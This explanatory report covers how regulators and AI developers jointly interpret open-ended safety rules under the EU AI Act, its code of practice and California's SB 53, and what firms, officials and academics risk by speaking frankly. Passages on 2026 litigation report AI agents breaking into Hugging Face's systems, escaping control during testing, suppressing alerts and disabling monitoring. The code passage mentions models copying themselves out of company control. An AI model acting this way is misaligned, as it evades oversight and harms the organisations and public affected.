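# How Regulators and AI Firms Jointly Interpret Safety Rules

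## What does it mean for regulators and AI firms to interpret a safety rule together?

In joint interpretation, a regulator and the firms it regulates reach a working understanding of what a rule requires. The practice is common in banking, workplace safety and pollution control, where legislators write duties in general words and leave others to apply them. AI safety law now depends on it too. The European Union's AI Act (2024) and California's SB 53 (2025) impose safety duties on the companies that build the most capable AI models. Many of those duties depend on words such as "adequate", "appropriate" and "reasonable". A company has to decide what such a word means for a particular model, and an official has to decide whether that answer is good enough. Much of this work happens before anyone alleges a breach, in meetings, written questions, draft documents and published guidance.

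### The parties and the texts they use

A developer, which EU law calls a "provider", builds and supplies an AI model or system. A deployer, such as a hospital or an employer, uses an AI system in its own work. The regulator supervises companies and can usually punish a breach. In the EU, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Standards bodies write technical specifications that companies can follow to show that they meet a legal duty, and courts settle disputes over what the law means. The AI Act's safety duties for general-purpose models fall on developers, but a deployer may be the first to see a model fail.

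These parties work with several layers of text, which differ in who writes them and how far they bind.

| Text | Who writes it | Whom it binds | Who has the last word on its meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute, such as the AI Act or SB 53 | The legislature | Every company that meets the statute's definitions | The courts, and for EU law the Court of Justice of the EU |
| European harmonised standard | A European standards body, at the Commission's request | No one directly, but a developer can follow it to show compliance | The courts, if a dispute turns on whether the developer met the statute |
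| EU code of practice | Independent experts | Companies that choose to sign | The AI Office in daily supervision, then the courts |
| Safety framework (a policy for assessing and reducing severe risks) | The developer | The developer; under SB 53 the state can fine a large developer that breaks its own framework | The regulator in the first instance, then the courts |
| Guidance | The regulator | No court, though officials usually follow it | The courts |
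| Informal advice in a meeting, email or speech | An individual official | No one | The regulator, which may change its mind, then the courts |

The European Commission's official page about the code of practice, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), describes it as a voluntary tool that independent experts prepared with the involvement of many interested groups. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, then confirmed that developers can rely on the code to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty. They also meet in a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to discuss how to apply the code.

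A developer may refuse to sign the voluntary code, as Meta did, but the code still has some influence on how it shows that it complies with the Act. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the AI evaluation organisation METR, quotes the relevant texts. Under Article 55, a developer that follows neither the code nor a harmonised standard has to show "alternative adequate means of compliance". Commission guidelines suggest that it compare its own measures with those in the code, and warn that it may receive more requests for information because the AI Office will know less about how it complies.

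Neither the code nor the guidelines can bind a court. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that a developer that follows the code's copyright chapter still depends on how national courts and the Court of Justice read copyright law. The same holds for the safety duties, since the Court of Justice has the final say on what EU legislation means. In practice, a judge may never hear the question. Julia Black's *Managing Discretion* (2001), a review of research on how officials enforce rules, found that agencies sometimes avoid prosecution because they fear losing control of a rule's meaning. Even if the agency won, the court could read the rule more laxly than the agency does and set an unhelpful precedent. If no court rules, officials and companies keep using the interpretation they worked out together.

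Many standards bodies face a different difficulty because they have no legal power. *‘Says who?’* (Black, 2017) examined whether and how three international bodies, which set standards for accounting, industry and forestry, tried to control the way others interpreted their norms. A body without legal power has to earn its authority, partly by showing that its standards work. European harmonised standards start with an advantage because the AI Act gives companies a reason to follow them.

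### Open words in the AI rules

The AI Act places extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", its term for large-scale harm that the most capable general-purpose models could cause. Kodama and Chen put the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training, unless the AI Office grants a waiver. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, lists the main duties as evaluating the models, assessing and mitigating systemic risks, and reporting serious incidents to the AI Office. Stated this generally, the duties don't specify how much is enough.

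The code's Safety and Security chapter goes further by having signatories write a safety framework and decide, before they release a model, whether its risks are acceptable. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, they have to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their models have not yet reached, and add a safety margin. The margin has to allow for abilities that emerge after testing, tests that fail to reveal all a model can do, and users who get around the safeguards. The procedure is fairly detailed, but the developer proposes and justifies the line between acceptable and unacceptable risk, and the AI Office has to judge the proposal.

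The rest of the chapter leaves similar room for interpretation, as the passages Kodama and Chen quote show. Signatories must bring in "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" and give them "adequate access, information, time, and other resources". They don't need outside evaluators for a new model that counts as "similarly safe or safer", a category defined in an appendix to the code.

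SB 53 instead holds large developers to safety frameworks they write themselves. The law covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations, and it sets stricter requirements for large developers, defined as those whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they assess catastrophic risk and protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A developer that breaks its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Some of the statute's terms are also open to interpretation. Large developers need a "reasonable internal process" through which staff can report dangers anonymously. Staff who assess or manage risk can go to the authorities without retaliation if they have "reasonable cause to believe" that the company's activities pose a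 "specific and substantial danger" to the public.

Even exact reporting deadlines require interpretation. The code gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. SB 53 allows fifteen days for a critical safety incident and 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Someone still has to decide which disruptions are serious, when a risk is imminent, and on what day the company discovered the problem.

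### One phrase and two careful firms

Two conscientious readers can interpret the code's security rules very differently. Each signatory defines a "Security Goal" that names the attackers its defences must stop, given what its models can do now and may do later. The goal must cover outsiders who do not work for a state, insiders (including a model that copies itself out of the company's control) and "other expected threat actors". Signatories promise "appropriate security mitigations" to meet the goal.

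Suppose Firm A and Firm B have built models of similar ability. Firm A expects criminal groups and dishonest employees to try to steal its weights, so it restricts who can copy them, logs every access and pays specialists to attempt a break-in. Firm B expects a foreign intelligence service to want its weights, so it keeps them on isolated machines, even though this will slow its research. Both firms have a written goal, reasons for it and defences that match it. Their engineers might disagree about whether Firm A is naive or Firm B is wasteful, and the wording of the code would not settle the question.

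To decide between them, an official at the AI Office would need to know how dangerous the models would be in the wrong hands, who has tried to steal such models before, what each defence costs and whether it works. The two firms hold most of this information. Suppose the official then tells Firm A to plan for state attackers once its models pass a certain level of ability, a condition that appears nowhere in the code. If other signatories hear of it and adopt it, "appropriate" will have a fairly exact meaning that a newcomer could not find by reading the text.

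### Why better drafting does not remove the problem

A rule is a generalisation about cases that its author had in mind, so it will catch some harmless conduct and miss some that is harmful. Black (2008), in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation*, gives the example of a rule that a broker must execute every order for fewer than 10,000 securities within one business day. The purpose is to treat customers fairly, but some customers would do better if the broker spread their order over a longer period. A broker can also avoid the rule by bundling small orders together until they pass the threshold. California's threshold of 10^26 operations has the same weakness. A developer whose largest training run falls slightly short of it is outside the statute, however dangerous the model turns out to be.

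The same paper describes a real case that the rulebook did not cover. Five traders at Citigroup's London office wrote a program that placed sell orders on several European bond markets at the same moment. They sold €12.9 billion of government bonds within seconds and bought €3.8 billion back at lower prices, disrupting markets for days. They broke no specific rule, because nobody had foreseen the strategy. In 2005 the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, relied instead on two broad principles, on due care and the proper organisation of a firm's affairs. It fined Citigroup £4 million and made it give up £9.96 million in profits.

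Black argues that writing more detailed rules helps a legislature only up to a point, after which each added detail creates new gaps and new chances for provisions to contradict each other.

Safety rules can also become outdated. Schuett and colleagues assume that the risks of advanced AI are poorly understood and change quickly, and that many safety practices are still at an early stage. A law that named a particular test would still bind developers to it after researchers had found a better one. The code avoids this by making signatories keep their frameworks up to the "state of the art" and review them at least once a year after release, or sooner after a serious incident. But this also means that a testing method that satisfied the AI Office in January could be inadequate by December, even if the text of the code stayed the same.

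Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators have limited expertise and limited access to information, and that developers are best placed to invent new safety practices. If that is right, a regulator cannot work out what "adequate" testing is without asking the companies whose testing it has to judge, which gives those companies an opportunity to shape the answer.

### Principles and specific rules

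Lawyers describe this as a choice between principles and rules. In an example from Schuett and colleagues, a principle would require frontier AI systems, meaning the most capable general-purpose ones, to be "safe and secure", while a rule would require developers to test them for dangerous capabilities under a named protocol. Specific rules give developers more certainty and cost less to enforce than principles, but they date quickly and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better to change and suit a regulator that does not yet know which conduct would best serve its aim.

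The paper treats the choice between principles and specific rules as a spectrum. Policymakers can decide how detailed to make each requirement and change the level of detail as knowledge improves. They can also divide the work between legislation, regulation and voluntary standards. For frontier AI, the paper recommends that policymakers start mostly with principles, have regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers comply, and urgently build up regulators' capacity. More specific rules would probably follow over time.

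This advice rests on seven assumptions. Besides those already mentioned about risk, practice and knowledge, Schuett and colleagues assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, that regulators are better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules, and that frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty. They accept that anyone who rejects these assumptions may have reason to prefer an approach that relies more on rules. The assumption about uncertainty is more plausible for a few very large companies than for small ones. A more serious problem is that the plan needs close oversight, because developers can't be left to follow their own interests, but regulators start out without the expertise to provide it. Schuett and colleagues therefore call on regulators to build capacity. Until they have done so, a principle such as "safe and secure" leaves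 much of the judgement to the developer.

The EU arrangement, which came later, resembles the paper's proposal. The statute sets general duties, and a code that is easier to revise contains more detailed commitments. A few numbers appear at a still more detailed level. For example, the code says evaluators need adequate time with a model before release and recommends at least twenty business days.

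### Regulation as conversation

Black, a law professor at the London School of Economics when she wrote these papers, looked for certainty in the dealings between the people involved rather than in detail alone. *Regulatory Conversations* (Black, 2002) defines such conversations as "the communicative interactions that occur between all involved in the regulatory 'space'". This includes formal consultation, but also an inspector's remark during a visit, a trade association's handbook and a lawyer's telephone call to an official.

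The article borrows five claims from discourse analysis, the study of how people use language in social settings. First, meaning varies with context, and people who develop a shared way of speaking can coordinate what they do. Second, communication creates identities, which affect how people act. Third, language shapes what people think and what they count as knowledge. Fourth, language is tied to power, because a vocabulary carries the values and judgements of the group that uses it. Fifth, all of this is open to dispute and can change. The claim about power applies to AI. If developers coin most of the terms in which officials discuss risk, such as the names of capability tiers, officials may find it harder to raise a worry that the terms do not cover.

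Black's 2008 paper applies the idea to principles-based regulation, which relies mainly on broad statements of purpose rather than detailed rules. On this account, a rule is certain when the regulator, the firms and any tribunal that might hear a case share an understanding of it. Precise wording can help them reach that understanding but does not guarantee it. Black cites research on the accounting rules relevant to Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. The American and British provisions were almost identical, but the two systems applied them differently.

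People who share such an understanding form what Black calls an "interpretive community". Her example is AIM, the London Stock Exchange's junior market. Each company on AIM must retain a nominated adviser, who guides it on rules that are often written as principles, such as a duty to have "appropriate" corporate governance. Advisers, companies and the exchange dealt with one another repeatedly and came to expect the same things. For example, the rules set no minimum share of capital that a company had to offer to the public, but people in the market knew that the exchange's rule of thumb was at least 10%. Newcomers who did not share these assumptions disrupted this arrangement, and in 2007 AIM restated its rules to make some of the assumptions explicit.

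The FSA's Treating Customers Fairly programme shows how a regulator can deliberately build a shared reading. It began with one principle, that a firm must pay due regard to its customers' interests and treat them fairly. The FSA set out six outcomes it wanted, including products designed for identified groups of consumers and no unreasonable barriers to switching or complaining. Firms devised their own systems to reach them. FSA staff then examined how firms designed, marketed and sold their products and what they did after the sale, and the FSA published examples of poor practice and of good practice that other firms could copy. Consultants carried methods from one company to the next. Black stresses how intrusive this was, contrary to the common view that principles mean light supervision.

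According to the theory of legal endogeneity, businesses control how an unclear law is interpreted. They set up departments and procedures that signal compliance and reflect their own commercial values, and legal officials come to accept those structures as what the law requires. *Beyond Endogeneity* (2014) tested this theory against a detailed case study of the Treating Customers Fairly programme. It concluded that the regulator and the firms' professional staff built the meaning together, agreeing on some points and clashing on others, in ways that affected how the rules worked. This finding counts against the idea that regulators always defer to firms, but it comes from one programme in one industry, where the regulator examined firms' operations closely. A newer agency with fewer experts might defer more.

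Shared responsibility also causes steady friction over who should do the interpreting. Black reports that firms want specific guidance, while regulators want firms to work things out themselves and do not want to become unpaid consultants. Yet Black and Martin Lodge observed that regulators, like firms, prefer "the comfortable certainties of checklists". Their article for the research centre carr, *Encouraging regulatory conversations* (2015), drew on a series of private meetings between British regulators.

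### Black's paradoxes

That preference helps to explain the first of seven paradoxes in Black's 2008 paper, which is that general principles often acquire very specific meanings in use. An official who has approved one arrangement finds it easier to approve the same one again, and consistency is a virtue in a public body. Sometimes the regulator has made a deliberate policy choice but never put it in the rules. Insiders then have a certainty that the text doesn't provide, while everyone else faces a detailed rule they cannot read. Several communities may also form around one principle, each with its own interpretation. The same could happen to "adequate" time in the code, if evaluators and developers came to treat it as meaning the recommended twenty business days.

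Managers can understand what a regulator wants from a principle written in plain language. But when the regulator keeps explaining it in speeches, reports and letters, companies begin to fear that they have missed something, and compliance staff search every speech for hints of a change. Lawyers also complain about how regulators interpret rules. Lawyers are trained to read texts by settled methods and rely on precedent, while regulators tend to reason from a rule's purpose and may treat each case on its merits. The two groups can therefore read the same sentence and disagree about what counts as a valid argument over its meaning.

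Other paradoxes concern how firms and enforcers behave. Principles leave firms free to choose their methods, but a firm that cannot predict the regulator's view may copy its competitors or do whatever looks safest. Black uses the term "interpretive risk" for the chance that the regulator will later reject a firm's reading. Regulators have to punish some breaches to keep the principles credible, but if they punish every mistake, firms demand detailed rules to protect themselves, and those rules replace the principles. Having to exercise judgement gives a strong compliance department more influence within the firm but may overwhelm a weak one. The ethical danger is that once staff treat a wrong reading as a risk to manage, they can start to weigh the consequences of getting caught against the gain from breaking the rule.

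The last paradox is about trust, which Black thinks is the key to many of the others. A firm has to trust that the regulator will apply a principle predictably and will not punish an honest mistake harshly. The regulator has to trust that the firm is pursuing the rule's purpose and not just trying to do the minimum. Conversations about a principle can strengthen this trust, but they cannot begin without some of it. Where trust is missing, the principles remain in the rulebook but nobody applies them as intended.

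Black does not explain how two parties acquire the trust they need at the start, which is a gap for anyone applying her account to AI. The AI Office is a young regulator, and the companies it supervises have little history of answering to one. Finance offers only limited reassurance. By the time Black's paper appeared, a parliamentary committee had found a "substantial failure of regulation" in the FSA's supervision of Northern Rock, a failed British bank. The committee criticized how the FSA used risk to set its priorities, so its finding does not refute the case for principles, but it does show that a regulator with an attractive theory of supervision can still miss a failing firm.

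### Lobbying, penalties and self-regulation

Interpreting a law together is different from lobbying over it, which aims to change the text. A developer that urges legislators to delete a testing duty wants a different rule, whereas one that asks the AI Office which tests are adequate accepts the duty and wants to know how to meet it. The distinction is clear for statutes but less so for lower-level texts such as guidance. A company that comments on draft guidance is trying to influence the wording of a document that itself interprets a statute.

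Bargaining over a penalty usually begins once the regulator believes that a company has broken a rule. The two sides may argue about the size of a fine or the time allowed for repairs, and they can settle while still disagreeing about what the rule meant. In daily enforcement, though, bargaining and interpretation often overlap. Black notes in the 2001 review that officials who enforce a rule are also deciding what counts as compliance. Pollution and safety inspectors often tolerate imperfect conditions while a firm installs equipment or trains its staff, and they may overlook an occasional lapse by a firm with a good record. They may also reject conduct that fits the letter of a rule but defeats its purpose. The threat of punishment remains in the background and can make persuasion easier, provided that firms believe the regulator would carry it out.

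Under pure self-regulation, companies write their own standards and judge their own performance. Joint interpretation requires someone outside the company who can reject its reading of a rule. Industry can still do much of the drafting. The FSA cut its own rules on money laundering to two pages and relied on guidance from an industry steering group. It also began to "confirm" guidance written by trade bodies. A firm that followed confirmed guidance could cite it in its defence, and the FSA undertook not to use a firm's departure from the guidance against it. If officials never use their power to reject a company's reading, the arrangement becomes self-regulation in practice, and critics may call it regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms instead of the public.

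SB 53 is close to this border. A large developer writes the framework that it must then obey, and because it can be fined for breaking its promises, it has a reason to promise little. The statute limits how little it can promise by listing the subjects a framework must cover, and the state can also fine a large developer that fails to publish a compliant framework. An official could therefore object that a framework is too vague to describe the company's approach, but the statute does not specify how much detail a description needs.

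## What does a firm risk by speaking openly, compared with an agency or a university?

An official who finds a safety framework too vague can ask the developer what it does in practice. A full answer may settle what the rule requires, but it may also reveal that the developer has not complied. Officials and academics also take risks when they talk frankly about a possible breach, but they can't be fined for the breach itself.

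*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers share safety information with governments, independent experts and one another. The ten researchers, from universities, policy institutes and Google DeepMind, expected developers to hesitate because a report could give commercial secrets to competitors, damage the developer's reputation or add to its legal liability. A developer also might not want to take these risks unless its rivals did the same. The researchers were writing before the EU or California could fine a frontier developer.

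### How a frank answer becomes a loss

Suppose a developer tells the AI Office that it gave outside evaluators five days with a new model instead of the recommended twenty, and asks whether that was "adequate". If the office says no, the developer has supplied the main fact in a case against itself.

Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. Below a turnover of €500 million, the limit is €15 million, so a developer with a turnover of €20 million could be fined up to three-quarters of it. A first breach that the developer reported itself might bring a much smaller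 fine. A developer also risks a fine if it refuses a request for information from the Commission.

A firm's answer to a regulator may also reach other agencies, and private plaintiffs can ask a court to order the firm to hand over relevant documents. American rules of evidence generally let a plaintiff use a company's own statements against it, including an employee's email about matters within that employee's job. Kolt and colleagues point out that if developers must disclose the results of safety tests, some may test less rigorously to avoid finding flaws they would have to report.

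Firms also risk losing legal privilege, the rule that keeps a client's communications with its lawyers confidential. In *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012), the federal appeals court for California and other western states held that a party who voluntarily gives privileged documents to the government cannot withhold them from a private opponent. EU protection is narrower in another way, because the Court of Justice ruled in *Akzo Nobel* (2010) that privilege does not cover advice from a company's in-house lawyers in the Commission's competition investigations. Privilege never covers the underlying facts, so the developer could be made to admit the five days anyway. But a regulator who wants to interpret a rule jointly will also ask why the firm thought five days was enough, and its actual reasons may be in a lawyer's memo.

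A listed company also has a duty to investors not to mislead the market about anything that matters to its share price. If it describes its safeguards as robust in its annual report while its staff privately tell a regulator that the safeguards are failing, shareholders who lose money can compare the two statements in court. If the problem is serious enough, the company may have to announce it, making public what its staff told the regulator in confidence.

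Disclosing trade secrets or security details can cause a firm losses even if it has done nothing wrong. The law protects a trade secret only while it remains secret, so one careless email from an official could destroy its value. A firm that wants to prove its defences "appropriate" has to describe them, and a description of who can copy the model's weights would help a thief. Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers send details of model design and training only to governments and leave them out of incident reports that go to competitors. They also warn that criminals could intercept a report or its intended recipients could misuse it.

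Disclosure can bring a political reaction within days. In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. By 4 August, 15 state attorneys general had written to OpenAI, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). They ordered the company to keep everything related to the intrusion and said it might have broken the law, "based on facts already in the public record".

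Executives may also be risking their own money. In a separate case about ChatGPT's effects on users, the Florida Department of Legal Affairs is seeking to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. A manager at risk of personal liability may be more cautious than the company's shareholders would want.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of OpenAI in September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack. Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that by early October Bonta's office had subpoenaed the company for more details about model security. Bonta sued on 16 November, alleging that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

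Bonta used OpenAI's own disclosures in his lawsuit against the company. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that OpenAI "recently admitted to the Attorney General's Office" that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta also drew on two of the company's publications. In October, OpenAI revealed that agents working inside the company were able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

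These statements are allegations in a complaint, and a court would still have to decide what to admit as evidence and what it proves. The complaint's introduction also doesn't specify whether OpenAI volunteered the figure of 80 or gave it in response to the subpoena. If the subpoena compelled the disclosure, the case is weaker evidence of what a firm risks by speaking voluntarily. The state also didn't depend on OpenAI for the central event, since Hugging Face discovered the attack and informed OpenAI. Bonta could probably have sued without the disclosures, but the figure of 80 helps him argue that the attack was part of a pattern.

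OpenAI's reticence also became part of the case. Bonta accuses the company of thwarting his investigation by answering subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and engaged constructively with his office. It also said the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. Both accounts could be true, because a company can publish a lot and still withhold the full list of incidents an investigator wants.

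Reassuring statements may have harmed OpenAI as much as its admissions did. Bonta bases his claim of deception on the company's earlier assurances that it tested its experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. If OpenAI had plainly described the weaknesses of its test environment, Bonta would have had less reason to call the company deceptive, but he might have had a stronger case that it knew the danger.

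Bonta is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation against each defendant (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If a judge counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000 per defendant. Counting every user whom OpenAI misled would produce a far larger sum. Bonta also wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up the profits it made from them, which could cost more than the penalties.

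A good working relationship did not prevent the 2026 suit. In September 2025, Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* reported that Bonta felt "encouraged" after talking to Altman about children's safety. The suit concerns a different danger, so Bonta did not go back on what he had said. But a firm that has satisfied an official on one subject can't assume the official will be lenient on another.

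Plaintiffs can also sue without an admission from the firm. In November 2026, four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over incidents in which agents had acted outside human control. The opening of the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites news reports for its account of those incidents, and an OpenAI guide only to define "agent".

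### The antitrust suit and the waiver debate

The lawsuit over a slowdown in AI development concerns what companies told the public and one another. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow AI development together for safety. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued the four companies. They allege that the companies made an agreement that violates section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against anticompetitive agreements, and argue that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable.

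The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* built their case almost entirely on executives' public statements. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, found no internal documents, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes in the complaint. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies to it as acceptance, and say the companies reached the agreement "in public". They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

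The complaint also cites Amodei's attempt to stay within the law. He wrote in his essay that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one, and OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that the request shows the companies knew of the antitrust risk, and that the decision to proceed proves intent. By that reasoning, a firm that asks in public whether a plan is legal gives its opponents evidence that it had doubts.

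Huamani reports that the plaintiffs don't object to companies asking for regulation or an exemption, or to each company slowing down on its own. In American law, the Noerr-Pennington doctrine broadly protects competitors who petition the government together. The plaintiffs still have to show that the companies made an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint must contain facts that suggest an agreement, not merely similar behaviour. Public praise for an essay could reflect only a shared opinion. Lehane's remark may help the plaintiffs more because it describes joint work, but companies can work together on safety without agreeing to slow down.

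The suit intensified a debate over whether companies need an exemption from antitrust law. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts whether existing law could deal with competitors who agreed to slow or coordinate new AI capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would help. Some suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department states whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. The Chamber published excerpts without naming the experts or giving a count, so the report is more useful for its arguments than as a measure of expert opinion.

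One expert thought courts could already tell legitimate cooperation from harmful restraints, and warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another wanted guidance because the law may not let courts weigh safety against lost competition, and cited *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), in which the Supreme Court rejected public safety as a justification for engineers' ban on competitive bidding. A third feared a "slippery slope" if companies coordinated explicitly without an exemption or guidance.

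Some lawyers think the companies can already do more. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight. One drawback of a review letter is that companies must describe their plan to the Justice Department before they know its answer.

The political response to the request for a waiver was mostly hostile. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would grant an exemption to such powerful companies. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that Andrew Ferguson, the head of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both regulation and exemptions. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI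 Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Outside government, Hanley and Rao (2026) called it a "ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

This matters for joint interpretation because regulators often meet several competitors at once, as the AI Office does in the Signatory Taskforce. Companies that compare methods for testing a model are unlikely to reduce competition much. If they also agree not to release a model before a certain date, they are much closer to the conduct alleged in *Buist*.

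### Large developers, small firms and deployers

Large developers attract the biggest claims because they can pay them, and many regulators and plaintiffs may use the same statement against them. These companies can also afford to have lawyers check each answer before they send it, which protects them but may make the answers too cautious to help the regulator.

A small developer may gain more from a regulator's advice than a large one because it can't buy the same advice elsewhere. It may also be less able to survive a fine, a leaked method or the loss of its only large customer. But a company can't pay out more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it less reason to take care if its assets would not cover the harm it might cause. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, uses the legal term "judgment-proof" for such firms. The limit on their losses might make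 them more willing to speak, or less interested in whether they comply at all.

Trout also describes how one company's accident can damage the whole AI industry's reputation, as the 1979 Three Mile Island accident damaged nuclear power's. A firm that reports a near miss may therefore annoy its competitors as well as its investors. Insurance does not always encourage openness. Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, notes that sceptics have found insurers who encouraged customers to hide information to avoid liability.

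Deployers face a different mix of risks from developers. Suppose a hospital notices that an AI tool misses some urgent cases. It has no model design to protect, but a report could alarm patients, support a claim that doctors relied on the tool for too long, or breach a confidentiality clause in the supply contract. If the hospital can't easily replace the tool, it may complain privately to the developer rather than tell the regulator.

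### What officials risk

Officials aren't penalized for a company's breach, but they may be blamed for missing it, as the FSA was over Northern Rock. If an official writes down a concern about a model and does nothing more, the note is evidence that the agency knew. This gives cautious officials a reason to discuss doubts by phone instead of in writing.

An agency's friendly relations with companies can also look like regulatory capture. Borak (2026), in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*, reported that Google DeepMind and Anthropic favoured industry-led safety practices alongside government oversight. If an agency adopted such a practice after private meetings, critics could say the companies had written their own rules. The charge might be unfair, since the practice could be the best available, but the agency would struggle to rebut it without publishing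 what the companies had told it in confidence.

Agency officials also have to be careful because companies can use their remarks against the agency in court. If an AI Office official told a workshop that nobody yet knew what "adequate" testing meant, a developer that was later fined would quote the remark to the judge. If an official declared a company guilty before hearing its side, the company could argue that the agency had prejudged the case.

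Members of the public can request official documents under the American Freedom of Information Act and the EU's rules on access to documents. Both have exceptions, including ones for commercial secrets and some investigation records. But officials cannot always predict which notes a reviewer or judge will release, and firms that know this may tell officials less.

Agencies also depend on firms for information, especially where companies cooperate voluntarily. Kolt and colleagues contrast AI with aviation, where regulators can inspect new aircraft technology extensively, and with finance, where they get privileged access to new products. As an example of regulators being caught off guard, they cite early drafts of the EU's AI Act, which did not address foundation models, the broad class that includes today's general-purpose systems. An agency that relies on a developer's goodwill to test its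 models may hesitate to criticise that developer. In the EU, the power to fine developers for withholding information reduces this dependence, although officials still need to know what to ask for.

### What academics risk

Researchers who test models often need accounts or special access that a company can withdraw. In a similar case in 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers studying political advertising on its platform, saying they had broken its rules on collecting data. A law professor who works from published documents risks less than a computer scientist who needs to run thousands of tests.

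Companies can also affect research through grants, free computing power and jobs. Academic and company research can overlap closely. Kolt, for example, belonged to the University of Toronto but worked on the reporting paper at Google DeepMind. This does not show that the company influenced the paper's conclusions, and the paper asks developers to disclose more.

A company that dislikes a finding may threaten to sue for defamation or breach of contract. Even a weak claim can take up months of a researcher's time, and some universities defend their staff more firmly than others.

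Kolt and colleagues propose letting independent experts see safety information that the public cannot, if they can keep it secure. An expert who accepted these terms could give a regulator better advice but might be unable to publish the evidence behind it. Some findings, such as a method for getting a model to help with a biological weapon, would be dangerous to publish even if the company had no objection.

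### The three compared

| | Firm | Government body | University researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it usually knows | Test results, incidents and its own reasons | What firms report and what it can demand | Published material and whatever access it can get |
| Legal risk from speaking | Fines, damages and court orders | A court may overturn its decision | Claims for defamation or breach of contract |
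| Information it may lose control of | Legal advice, trade secrets and security details | Internal notes and evidence from firms | Unpublished data and confidential material |
| Whom it depends on | Customers, investors and regulators | Firms, legislators and the courts | Funders, employers and firms that grant access |
| Likely public criticism | It is unsafe or dishonest | It is incompetent or captured | It is biased for or against industry |
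| Strongest reason to speak | To learn what the rule requires | To guide firms and warn the public | To publish findings and correct mistakes |

Individuals can differ from these typical positions. A junior researcher whose visa and salary depend on one grant may have more to lose personally than a senior manager at a large developer.

Academics and officials can discuss a possible breach more freely than firms can. If a professor says that five days was too short for outside testing, readers will take it as an opinion, because the professor did not choose the five days and may not know why the firm did. If the firm's head of safety says the same thing, a plaintiff can present it as an admission by someone who knew the facts, and may argue that the firm released the model even though it knew the testing period was too short.

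Agency officials can speak more freely than firms but less freely than academics. They can talk openly about what a rule ought to require, and their agency will not pay a fine if a developer has broken it. But once they investigate a company, fairness and confidentiality limit what they can say, so officials who want a frank discussion may prefer hypothetical cases. Firms can join in more easily if nobody has to say whether the example is their own, but the answer may leave out the detail that made the real case difficult.

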